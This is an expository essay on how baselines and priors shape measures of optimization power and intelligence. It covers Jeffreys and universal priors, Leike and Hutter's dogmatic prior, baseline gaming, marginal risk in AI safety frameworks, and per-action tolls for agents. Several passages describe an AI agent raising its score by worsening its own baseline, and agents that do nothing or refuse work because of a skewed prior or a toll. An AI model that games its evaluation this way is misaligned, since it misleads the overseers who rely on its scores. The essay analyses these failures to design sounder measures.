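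One compromise in the same paper adds a thousandth of an observation to each outcome's count, which gives the two observed outcomes probabilities of about 50% and 25% and leaves 25% for the rest. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) calls it somewhat disappointing that the new methods have so little in common with the original approach, which typically gave a unique solution. The choice among the single priors makes no difference for a baseline, because before any observations Jeffreys's prior and the compromise both give each outcome a probability of 1/1,000, which returns the evaluator to the uniform distribution.

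### Priors that don't add up to one

Another defect of the prior for stopping at a fixed number of successes is that its integral is infinite, so no rescaling can make it equal 1. This happens because the prior behaves like the log-uniform density 1/θ near zero. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*. Under it, the probability of a success rate of 0.9 or more is undefined, and so is the corresponding number of bits.

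Bernardo, Irony and Singpurwalla (1997) point out in *Non-informative priors do not exist* that ruling out success rates below some small number makes this prior proper. The score then depends on the cut-off, just as it depended on the smallest edge length for the cubes. A rate of 0.9 or more scores 3.2 bits if the cut-off is 0.01 and 4.0 bits if it is 0.0001, and the score grows without limit as the cut-off approaches zero.

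For estimation the cut-off hardly matters. After ten successes in 100 trials, the posterior puts less than a millionth of its probability on rates below 0.01. This is the usual defence of improper priors, and Berger and colleagues prove a version of it. For any given data, the posteriors from wider and wider ranges approach the posterior from the improper prior. They also show that this isn't enough to justify an improper prior. In an example they take from Fraser, Monette and Ng, θ is a positive whole number and the observation x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1, or half of θ rounded down. A flat prior over all whole numbers gives a probability of 2/3 that θ is either 2x or 2x + 1. But that is true only when x is half of θ rounded down, which happens a third of the time. The prior 1/θ, also improper, doesn't have this problem.

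The *marginalization paradox*, which Dawid, Stone and Zidek described in 1973, shows that improper priors can also make two sound analyses of the same data disagree. In a small version of one of their examples, a machine breaks down three times, after running for ten hours each time. Its breakdown rate doubled after either the first run or the second, with equal prior probability, and nobody knows the original rate. Anna puts a flat prior on the original rate and gets a 45% chance that the change came after the first run. Her answer depends only on the ratios between the running times, and the probabilities of those ratios don't depend on the original rate. Ben analyses the ratios alone, so he needs no prior for the rate, and gets 51%. No prior for when the change happened would let Ben match Anna on every possible set of running times.

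Kass and Wasserman reproduce the proof that this can't happen with proper priors. Collecting some data before computing a score doesn't by itself make an improper prior safe, because the posterior may be a proper distribution and still conflict with another legitimate analysis. Bernardo and colleagues conclude that no single prior can suit every question about a model with several unknowns.

### Conventions

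Jeffreys at first held that a given body of evidence justifies exactly one probability. Kass and Wasserman describe how he softened this view. In 1955 he wrote that if several rules turned out equally good, scientists could choose one by international agreement, as they had for units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman favour this view of priors as conventions. They compare a prior from a formal rule to the default setting in a computer program, and say it can be useful without representing ignorance. They call Jeffreys's rule and its variants "the default among the defaults", but only for large samples. When there are few data for each unknown, they consider it dangerous to trust any default. A baseline for optimization is an extreme case of this problem because there are no data at all.

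No international agreement followed. Ghosh (2011) wrote in *Objective Priors* that the catalogue of such priors had become "prohibitively large", and statisticians needed criteria for choosing among them. Choosing a prior also differs from choosing a unit. A length reported in feet or in metres is the same fact, whereas 2.3 and 3.3 bits for the same system come from different claims about how often unoptimized systems do well.

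Later defenders have mostly claimed less for these priors. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, compares a reference prior to a jury whose members have no connection with the case, so that the testimony outweighs whatever they thought beforehand. In the 1997 dialogue Bernardo goes further, saying that nobody should interpret such a prior as a probability distribution, because it is only a device for obtaining posteriors. That applies to proper priors too. If Bernardo is right, the 20% in the first table isn't the probability of anything, and the 2.3 bits are the logarithm of a number meant only for computing posteriors. Sprenger suggests a modest role that survives this objection. An analyst can report the result from a reference prior beside the result from their own prior, to show how much their opinions contributed.

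### A baseline that the data never correct

In estimation, the choice between these priors soon matters little. If the system succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, the posterior mean of its success rate is 88.5% with a uniform prior and 89.2% with Jeffreys's. But the trials don't change the baseline, which describes systems that nobody has optimized. Even after a million trials, the two default probabilities still differ by a factor of two, and the scores by one bit.

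Another problem is that Jeffreys's prior makes success rates near 0 and 1 more probable because trials distinguish nearby rates more easily there. That property of the test gives no reason to think that unoptimized systems tend to be very good or very bad.

These priors are better used to estimate a baseline from evidence. Suppose an evaluator tests 200 unoptimized systems and six reach a success rate of 0.9. A uniform prior over the share of unoptimized systems that reach this rate gives an estimate of 7/202, or 4.9 bits, and Jeffreys's prior gives 6.5/201, or 5.0 bits. The two priors disagree more when the outcome is rare. If none of 300 systems reaches 0.9, the uniform prior gives 1/302, or 8.2 bits, and Jeffreys's gives 0.5/301, or 9.2 bits.

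### A prior over the amount of optimization

Another approach puts a reference prior on the degree of optimization. Suppose an optimizer draws N options at random from the default distribution and keeps the best. If u is the share of the default probability on outcomes worse than the one it keeps, then u has probability density N·u^(N−1). An observer who knows u but not N can use this to estimate N, which needn't be a whole number.

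The Fisher information about N is 1/N², so Jeffreys's prior is 1/N. This prior is improper, but a single observation gives a proper posterior with a mean of 1/(−ln u). An outcome that scores 10 bits of optimization power gives a mean of about 1,023 options, which is again 10 bits. The method also measures uncertainty. For a system that reaches a success rate of exactly 0.9, with a uniform default, the mean is 9.5 options, but the central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.2 to 35. If the same optimizer produces ten such systems, the range narrows to between 4.6 and 16.

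Here the prior serves its intended purpose, because N is an unknown that further observations can estimate more precisely. But u still has to come from a default distribution. If the evaluator replaces the uniform default with Jeffreys's prior over success rates, u falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the average estimate of N falls from 9.5 to 4.4. More observations make this disagreement worse. After 100 systems with success rates of exactly 0.9, the 95% range for N is 7.7 to 11.4 under the uniform default and 3.5 to 5.3 under Jeffreys's prior.

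## Simplicity-weighted priors

An evaluator can compute a Jeffreys prior or a reference prior only after choosing a statistical model and an experiment. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that requires neither. It describes outcomes and environments with computer programs, so it covers every one that a computer can simulate, and it gives more probability to those with shorter programs.

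### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a trillion 0s in a row, which a very short loop can print. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there aren't enough short programs. Fewer than one string in 500 has one at least ten bits shorter.

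The programs run on a *universal machine*, a computer that can imitate any other computer given the right instructions. The *universal prior* gives x a weight of 2^−K(x), so each extra bit of program halves the weight. Hypotheses and environments get their weights the same way.

The complexity of a string depends on the machine, but switching machines changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every string (the *invariance theorem*). Suppose machine V needs an interpreter of c bits to imitate machine U. If we put the interpreter in front of the shortest program for x on U, V prints x too, so x is at most c bits more complex on V than on U. The same argument works in the other direction with a different interpreter.

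The theorem made the universal prior look like an objective default. Describing the iron cubes by volume instead of edge length changed the uniform distribution, but here it adds at most a constant to the description length, for the few instructions needed to convert between the two. The prior also predicts well on any machine. If a program generates a sequence of bits, a predictor that uses the universal prior makes at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity in mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. Changing the machine changes that limit by a constant.

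But a constant number of bits can be very large. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string s of a million coin tosses, which has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 on an ordinary machine. A second machine prints s whenever its program starts with 0, and otherwise passes the rest of the program to the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above 1/2. If someone wanted exactly s and got it, their optimization power is about a million bits when the default distribution is the ordinary machine's prior, and less than one bit when it is the second machine's.

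### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment in their theory is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. If V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, the agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

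where the sum runs over all computable environments. The universal prior is a default distribution over tasks here, much as POWER needs a default distribution over goals.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that usually chooses the simpler rule should therefore get a higher score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for these weights.

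AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts from the universal prior, updates it on everything it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the complexity of every string.

### The dogmatic prior

AIXI has the highest score only if the agent and the measure use the same universal prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows what can happen when the two priors differ. The paper uses the fact that mixing any computable environment into a universal prior, with almost any weight, produces another universal prior.

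To build a *dogmatic prior*, they first choose any computable policy, such as "do nothing". They then define a special environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. (The weights of a universal prior needn't add up to 1.)

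Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, and ε is 0.01. An agent with this prior starts out 99% sure that it is in the special environment. It stays that sure as long as it obeys, because both parts of the prior make the same predictions for an obedient agent. If it deviates, it expects a value of at most 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099, since there is only about a 1% chance that the punishment isn't real. So if the agent expects doing nothing to be worth 0.02, it does nothing, even if acting is worth 0.9 under the ordinary prior.

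This leads to several results about intelligence scores:

- An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on the ordinary measure. One only has to choose a terrible policy as the dogma.
- The ordinary AIXI can score close to 0 on a measure that uses another universal prior, while other agents score close to 1. Let one environment have a weight of 0.999 and give a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores less than 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores more than 0.999.
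- Any computable policy can score close to the maximum. With "do nothing" as the dogma, the ideal agent does nothing for as long as rewards matter much, so an agent that simply does nothing gets almost the same score.

Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, under which all policies have the same expected reward, for agents that care only about a fixed number of steps. If there are two possible actions, the machine uses one random bit per step and switches the agent's action to the other one whenever the bit is 1. The environment therefore receives a random action whatever the agent chooses.

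### Why the constant matters more for a score

A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. A hundred extra mistakes in a million predictions hardly matter. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If a bad prior leads it to avoid a safe action, it never learns that the action was safe, and the prior keeps influencing its choices.

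Making the agent explore can fix this problem. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring version that eventually does well on average in every computable environment, whichever machine defines its prior. However, it must sometimes take actions that its own model predicts are very likely to be disastrous.

Exploration doesn't correct the measure, because Υ averages over environments using weights set in advance, which the agent's observations can't change. A difference of c bits in complexity changes a weight by a factor of 2^c. A ten-bit difference can therefore multiply an environment's weight by 1,024, which can reverse a ranking in an average that always lies between 0 and 1.

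### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that machines with a built-in dogma are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a trusted reference machine, and be imitated by it, using a short interpreter in each direction. Leike and Hutter point out that someone still has to choose the reference machine.

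The test is also weaker than it looks. By their calculation, a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. For the reference machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the interpreter mainly has to encode the reference machine, the dogma and ε. "Do nothing" is about the shortest possible dogma, so a machine with that dogma could easily pass.

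Müller tried to do without a trusted machine. In the example with the million coin tosses, the odd machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the odd one. Müller therefore imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine, which would turn it into one machine after another. If it spent a stable long-run share of its time as each machine, these shares would be natural weights, and unnatural machines would get little weight.

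No such shares exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of machines in which the probability of each machine turning into the next approaches 1 so quickly that the process may follow the chain forever. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but then the evaluator has to choose the set.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Before a machine can measure the complexity of a box of gas, someone must encode the gas as a string, and they could list either the positions or the velocities first. Relabelling the strings turns any set of machines with stable shares into another set that is just as good, so Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer to which machines are natural: any class of machines that is good for induction must exclude those with arbitrary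 weights. That rules out a class broad enough to contain every dogma but doesn't identify a single machine.

Another response is to stop looking for the right machine and trust only results that hold for all of them. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as normal practice in the mathematics of complexity. Almost no results about intelligence scores meet this standard. For any two policies that differ, a computable environment can reproduce the first situation in which they act differently, then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the first policy does and 0 to any other. Another environment can do the reverse. For each of these environments, some universal prior puts nearly all its weight on it, so each policy scores higher than the other under some universal prior.

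### Whether ordinary languages agree

In practice, nobody would use a machine with a built-in bias against acting. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines. Daniel C reports a similar argument in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* for any two computers people might realistically want to compare.

Whether the constant is small depends on what one is measuring. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that it is as large as an interpreter from one machine to the other. A very compact interpreter might take 1,000 bits, or 125 characters. That is negligible for a physical system whose description runs to billions of bits, but it could change the weight of an environment by a factor of up to 2^1000. Two real languages probably agree much better than this about most environments, since the theorem gives only an upper limit, but even a difference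 of a few bits is enough to matter.

Suppose one environment rewards an agent for repeating its last action and another rewards it for switching. In one language, the repeating environment takes 5 bits to describe and the switching environment takes 8, while a second language with a built-in "toggle" command reverses these lengths. Neither language is strange or contains a dogma, but an agent that always repeats itself earns a simplicity-weighted total of 1/32 from the two environments in the first language and 1/256 in the second. An agent that always switches earns 1/256 in the first and 1/32 in the second.

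Marklund and colleagues' orthogonal value is safer than Υ in this respect because their conclusion requires only a simple sequence that is neither very good nor very bad.

The *C-test*, which José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed in the 1990s, asks people or machines to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. It reduces the problem by including a question only if one explanation is much simpler than every alternative, so a modest change of reference machine doesn't change the correct answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* adapts the C-test by using a language model as the reference machine. A model that always picks its most likely output can serve this role because it can run programs through its written reasoning. This makes the choice of machine explicit, but another model may assign different complexities.

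Other researchers fix one reference machine throughout, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does after stating the invariance theorem. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the Legg-Hutter score to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, without needing exact thresholds. This use of the general idea is reasonable because the argument doesn't depend on any particular system's score.

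### The simplest environments decide the score

Another objection to Υ is that very simple environments dominate it. Suppose the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to describe. Winning every game instead of losing every game then adds at most 2^−1000 to an agent's score. Earning 1% more in a 10-bit environment adds about 0.00001, which is vastly more.

Legg and Hutter see part of this as an advantage. They rank Deep Blue below a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. The weighting is harder to defend when an agent that is good at thousands of complex tasks may also rank below the simple program because it is slightly worse at a handful of trivial ones. The simplest environments also count most towards the score, but their complexity is small compared with the length of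 an interpreter, so the choice of machine affects their weights most.

An agent can also exploit the measure by memorization. Leike and Hutter show that an agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum by copying AIXI's first actions from a long enough table and then doing anything at all, provided later rewards count for little.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares two agents without weighting environments. An agent wins if the environments where it earns more reward form a majority, and a rule called an *ultrafilter* defines which sets of environments count as majorities. Under a *free* ultrafilter, no finite set counts, so a few simple environments can't decide the result. But nobody can write down a concrete example of a free ultrafilter, and the result can depend on which one is used. If agent A does better in every even-numbered environment and agent B in every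 odd-numbered one, A wins under some free ultrafilters and B wins under others.

### Optimization as falling complexity

An evaluator can always declare afterwards that the actual outcome was the goal, as with the 30 coin tosses. Altair's *Draft*, an unfinished post on detecting optimization, answers this problem much as Yudkowsky does, but in terms of prior probabilities. A coin that always lands heads plausibly explains 20 heads in a row, but a coin made to produce one particular irregular sequence is too improbable beforehand to explain that sequence.

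A run of twenty heads also has a short description. Altair proposes that optimization generally shows up as a fall in the Kolmogorov complexity of a system's state. Any computable goal should leave some pattern that a short program can exploit.

An agent's optimization power, minus the bits needed to describe how it ranks states, gives an approximate lower bound on how much simpler the state it reaches is than a typical random state. Suppose a system has 2^1000 equally likely states and an agent reaches one of the best 2^700, which scores 300 bits. We can describe this state by giving the agent's ranking and the state's position in it. If the ranking takes 100 bits and the position takes 700, the description takes about 800 bits. A typical random state takes about 1,000, so the complexity has fallen by at least about 200 bits.

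The calculation assumes that the system started in a typical random state, which brings back the uniform default. An agent that starts from a simple state can achieve a great deal while raising complexity, for example by turning an empty room into a well-stocked library. A robot that throws everything out of a messy room lowers its complexity more than the robot that tidies it, even though nobody wanted an empty room. Falling complexity is therefore more useful as evidence that some process is producing order than as a measure of how well an agent achieved its goal. Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* that the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely to be simple, which supports Altair's idea, but only under certain circumstances.

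Complexity can't fall across the whole world. Daniel C explains that the laws of physics are reversible, so two different states never lead to the same later state. An agent that makes one part of the world more orderly must release heat, store the lost details in its memory, or use information it already has about that part. An evaluator who measures falling complexity therefore has to choose which part of the world to measure.

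### Charging for the prior

Kosoy proposed a measure of goal-directed intelligence that makes a dogmatic prior expensive. The evaluator may explain a policy by any prior and any utility function, but has to pay for both in bits. The policy's score is

complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well − complexity of the utility function − cost of the prior

for the explanation that gives the highest result. The cost of the prior is the KL divergence of the universal prior from it. If matching the policy takes a program of at least 500 bits, the utility function takes 60 and the prior costs 40, the score is 400 bits. "Do nothing" scores about zero under any prior, because the policy itself is a very short program. With the prior and the utility function fixed, this is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and 2^−K as their default probability.

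Changing the universal machine changes this score by at most a constant, whereas the same change can move Υ from near its minimum to near its maximum. Differences in the score that are smaller than the constant are still meaningless, but large ones can remain when the machine changes.

The basic version undervalues search. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible game is short, and most of its length is the rules, which the utility function must contain too, so its score is low. Kosoy's other version also counts computing time, adding one bit for each doubling if time and program length have equal weight. An exhaustive search that takes 2^300 steps then adds 300 bits, so a policy can score high if every way of matching it takes either a long program or a long computation. But the evaluator has to choose how much weight to give time relative to program length, and a different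 weight can change which of two policies scores higher.

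## How baselines can be gamed, and how to limit it

Every baseline depends on someone's choice of prior, comparison group or reference policy, and that person may gain from the result. An evaluator can pick the comparison that makes a system look good. The system's operator can choose a convenient baseline after seeing the score. An agent can also shift the baseline through its own actions.

### Evaluators, operators and agents

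Some tricks are crude, such as padding the list of outcomes with impossible ones or choosing a universal machine with the desired result built in. It is harder to catch an evaluator who tries several reasonable baselines and reports only the most flattering comparison. Suppose a system has no effect on costs, and an evaluator compares it with 20 baselines. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1. The 20 estimates average about zero, but the most flattering one shows a saving of $1.87 on average. An evaluator who reports only that estimate may have calculated it correctly, but readers can't discount it properly unless they know about the other 19.

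An operator usually has more at stake, because the score may determine what they pay. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database table, causing an expected loss of $5,000, and the operator owes that amount minus the expected loss under the default. If the default is to log a request for deletion, which is harmless, the operator owes the full $5,000. The operator then says that an employee would have deleted the table by hand at the same risk, so the charge should be zero. This may be true, but an operator who can make the claim after seeing the bill has a reason to make it whenever the bill is high.

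An agent can game a baseline without dishonesty or even a plan. If its score is the outcome minus the baseline, the score rises when the outcome improves and also when the baseline gets worse. Training that rewards the score will strengthen whichever habit raises it more easily. Unlike interference and offsetting, in which the agent changes the world to match a fixed baseline, this kind of gaming changes the baseline itself. The designer should therefore ask whether the baseline would have been the same whatever the agent did. A record made before deployment passes this test, but an average of recent conditions that the agent helped create does not.

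### Marginal risk and moving baselines

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release and what safeguards it needs. Many of these rules depend on how much a model adds to what people can already do. Suppose 2% of novices could carry out a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, 10% can with AI models already available, and 11% could with a new model. The new model adds nine percentage points to the 2021 baseline, but its *marginal risk*, the increase over what is available now, is one point.

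Each release then becomes part of the next release's baseline. Suppose a company accepts any model that raises the risk by at most a tenth, and every release uses the full allowance:

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 10% | 159% |
| 20th | 10% | 573% |

The same happens if two companies take turns and each compares its model with the other's latest.

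Tying the baseline to a date keeps it from shifting as public information and tools improve. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI measures AI self-improvement against its researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, keeps the 2021 comparison for biological and chemical risk. However, its lowest tier covers models with little advantage over publicly available information or search engines, without specifying a date. As public information improves, a model can give more help and still fit that description.

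Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses a date to set a baseline. One of its thresholds concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The test is whether a well-funded team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists, for example in a world where the best AI models were those of 2023.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines its weaponization thresholds by the "uplift" a model gives toward a threat scenario, so they are comparative too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is organized around capability levels. A capability level can be absolute, such as completing a certain attack without help, or relative, such as enabling a novice to do more than before. Only a relative level can drift as other tools improve.

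The dated baselines fix the point at which OpenAI considers a model dangerous, but the safeguards it then requires can depend on what rivals release. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when OpenAI introduced it.

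The last condition is weak on its own. Suppose a rival's safeguards fail against half of all attackers and OpenAI's fail against 1%. OpenAI could relax its safeguards until they failed against 40% and still be more protective than the rival. This would make no difference if attackers used only the rival's model, but if they tried both models, and the two sets of safeguards failed independently, their chance of success would rise from 50.5% to 70%. Preventing that increase depends on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

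### The case for marginal risk

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change. In the example with novices, withholding the new model lowers the risk by at most one percentage point, while users lose all the benefits it has over existing models. A comparison with 2021 would overstate how much harm the company can prevent by withholding the model.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now also argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare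 for.

Comparisons with rivals can also raise standards. If a competitor's protection is much better than Anthropic's and no more costly to adopt, Anthropic commits to a significant effort to match it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it has built or is about to build, it commits to delaying as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, notes that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment without lowering any existing protections, though GovAI's initial reaction was rather negative.

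### The case against it

Marginal risk can be small for each company even when the companies' combined risk is large. In the traffic example, either system was enough to lower the city's score by 40 points, so neither made a difference once the other was in place. Marginal risk analysis also treats other companies' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines it as taking account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But if a company's release prompts a rival to release its own model sooner, the risk from the rival's model was avoidable, and the company has raised the baseline for its next assessment.

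Anthropic's rules address part of this problem by requiring more than one comparison. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers, must both approve the risk report. These rules make the argument harder to use quietly, but they don't limit the total risk.

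A company can also redefine a baseline, sometimes for good reasons. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. The speed must be double both the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI and the rate expected now without AI. Suppose the first rate was a ninefold improvement a year, and progress would now have slowed to threefold without AI but is still ninefold with it. AI has then doubled the speed, since two years of threefold improvement also make ninefold, but progress is no faster than the earlier record, so the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic requires both comparisons because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady rate may just continue. That seems right for an alarm about acceleration, but measuring how much AI contributes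 to research requires the comparison without AI.

The timing of a change can also raise suspicion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. There are good reasons to revise rules that date mostly from 2023, but a company that revises a threshold as its models reach it could choose a new one that suits those models. OpenAI was still applying the old threshold on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. If a company reports each model's result under both the old and the new rules, outsiders can see what a revision changed.

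### Charging for actions against a contractual default

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a way to stop operators from naming a default after seeing the score. An insurer would charge for each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out. The charge would apply to actions with outside effects that the agent can't freely and instantly reverse, such as making a payment or writing to a database, but not to thinking.

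For each type of action, the contract names a *safe default*, the least committing action that serves the same intention:

| Intended action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Pay an invoice | Draft the payment for approval |
| Execute a trade | Make a simulated trade |
| Delete a database table | Log the proposed deletion |

The toll for an action is

risk of the loss if the agent acts − risk of the loss if it takes the safe default

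where the agent follows the same fixed policy afterwards in both cases. A negative toll counts as zero, so an agent earns no credit for reducing risk. Because the parties agree on the list beforehand, the operator can't replace "save a draft" with something riskier when the toll turns out to be high.

Chen's standard choice of risk measure is (1/γ)·ln(average of e^(γ × loss)), which gives large losses more weight than a simple average does. Suppose sending an email has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss and writing a draft has no risk. The email's average loss is $100, but with γ = 1/5,000 per dollar, its toll is $310.

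An operator might still try to save money by splitting a large action into small ones. Chen prevents this within an *underwriting boundary*, which might cover all refunds by one company in one currency during a rolling period. The insurer keeps a running total E of the company's exposure and sets a function Φ(E) for the total charge so far. Each new action then costs

Φ(E after the action) − Φ(E before the action)

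Suppose Φ is E² dollars, where E is the total refunded so far, in thousands of dollars. A single refund of $10,000 costs $100. Ten refunds of $1,000 cost $1, $3, $5 and so on up to $19, which also adds up to $100. Each charge is the increase in Φ since the previous refund, so the sum depends only on the starting and final totals. If the insurer priced every refund as though it were the first, the ten would cost only $10.

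The result doesn't cover splitting across boundaries. If two subsidiaries each refund $5,000 and the insurer keeps separate totals, they pay $25 each, which together is half what a single company would pay. Chen suggests combining accounts under common control and linking equivalent types of action, but leaves the full treatment of strategic operators to later work. Even within a boundary, the method assumes that the running total, together with outside conditions that splitting can't reset, captures everything about past actions that affects the risk. If the order of the actions also matters, an operator may be able to lower the charge by rearranging them.

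The agent also has a budget. The system estimates an upper limit for each action's toll and allows the action only if the remaining budget covers that limit. For example, with a budget of $1,000 and a limit of $400 per email, the agent can send two emails. The system blocks the third, saves it as a draft or asks a person. If the probability that all the upper limits hold together is at least 95%, the total toll of the executed actions stays within the budget with at least that probability.

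This guarantee is about accounting, and Chen doesn't claim that it improves the agent's behaviour overall. An agent that avoids one action with a high toll may do more harm elsewhere, or refuse to work if it has no safer alternative. The toll also depends on the chosen default, the policy assumed to follow, the risk formula, the boundary and the model of the environment. If the parties agree on a risky default at the start, the toll will be too low throughout.

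The safe default can also cause harm. If an agent needs to warn customers about a security breach, but the system overestimates the toll for sending the warning and the budget has run out, the warning may not be sent. The agent can still influence its baseline, because although the contract fixes which action is the default, the risk of that action depends on the current situation, which the agent's earlier actions helped to create. The insurer therefore has to charge for those effects when the earlier actions occur.

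### Sensitivity analysis

An evaluator who can't settle on one baseline can calculate the score for a whole set of them. This is *sensitivity analysis*. One useful set contains every distribution that agrees with the evaluator's default except for a share ε (epsilon), which may be wrong in any way. If the evaluator's default probability for an outcome at least as good is p, the true one lies between

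(1 − ε)·p and (1 − ε)·p + ε

The lower figure applies if the mistaken share never produces such an outcome, and the upper figure if it always does.

For the tidying robot, p is 1/2048. If up to 1% of the default distribution may be wrong, the true probability could be as high as 0.99/2048 + 0.01 = 0.0105, which gives 6.6 bits, or as low as 0.99/2048, which gives 11.01 bits. The reported 11 bits therefore become a range from about 6.6 to 11. The low end is plausible, since a 1% chance that the resident has asked a friend to tidy the room is enough to produce it.

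However small p is, the upper limit on the probability can't fall below ε. An evaluator can therefore never certify more than −log₂ ε bits. The table shows the lowest score consistent with different values of ε:

| Reported score | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 11 bits | 6.6 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| 20 bits | 6.6 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| 100 bits | 6.6 | 10.0 | 19.9 |

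With a possible error ε of 1% in the default, reports of 11, 20 and 100 bits all guarantee about the same number of bits. Certifying 20 bits requires confidence that less than a millionth of the default is wrong, which is hard to justify for anything as complicated as a household. The evaluator also has to choose ε, and an overconfident evaluator will set it too low. The past failure rate of the same kind of model is a better guide than the evaluator's confidence.

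Some conclusions hold despite much larger errors. If two robots each reach a definite outcome, and everyone agrees on the ranking of outcomes, the robot with the better outcome never scores lower, whatever the default distribution. Every outcome at least as good as the better one is also at least as good as the worse one, so the default probability of doing at least as well as the better robot can't be higher than that of doing at least as well as the worse one.

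Differences in probability are also less sensitive to errors in the baseline than logarithms are. If the robot always tidies the room, it raises the probability of a tidy room by 99.95 percentage points under the original default and by 98.95 points in the worst case. The 1% error that removes four bits from the logarithmic score changes this figure by one point. An evaluator can therefore be far more certain about how often the robot helps than about how unlikely the result was.

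### Five safeguards and where they fail

**Fixing the baseline in advance** stops operators and evaluators from choosing one to suit the result, but the baseline may become outdated. Suppose an evaluator records a default chance of 1/2048 for the tidy room in January, and in March the family hires a cleaner who tidies it three times out of four. In June the robot's official score is still 11 bits, although it should be 0.4. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing a rule instead of a number, such as the share of tidy rooms that month in similar homes without a robot.

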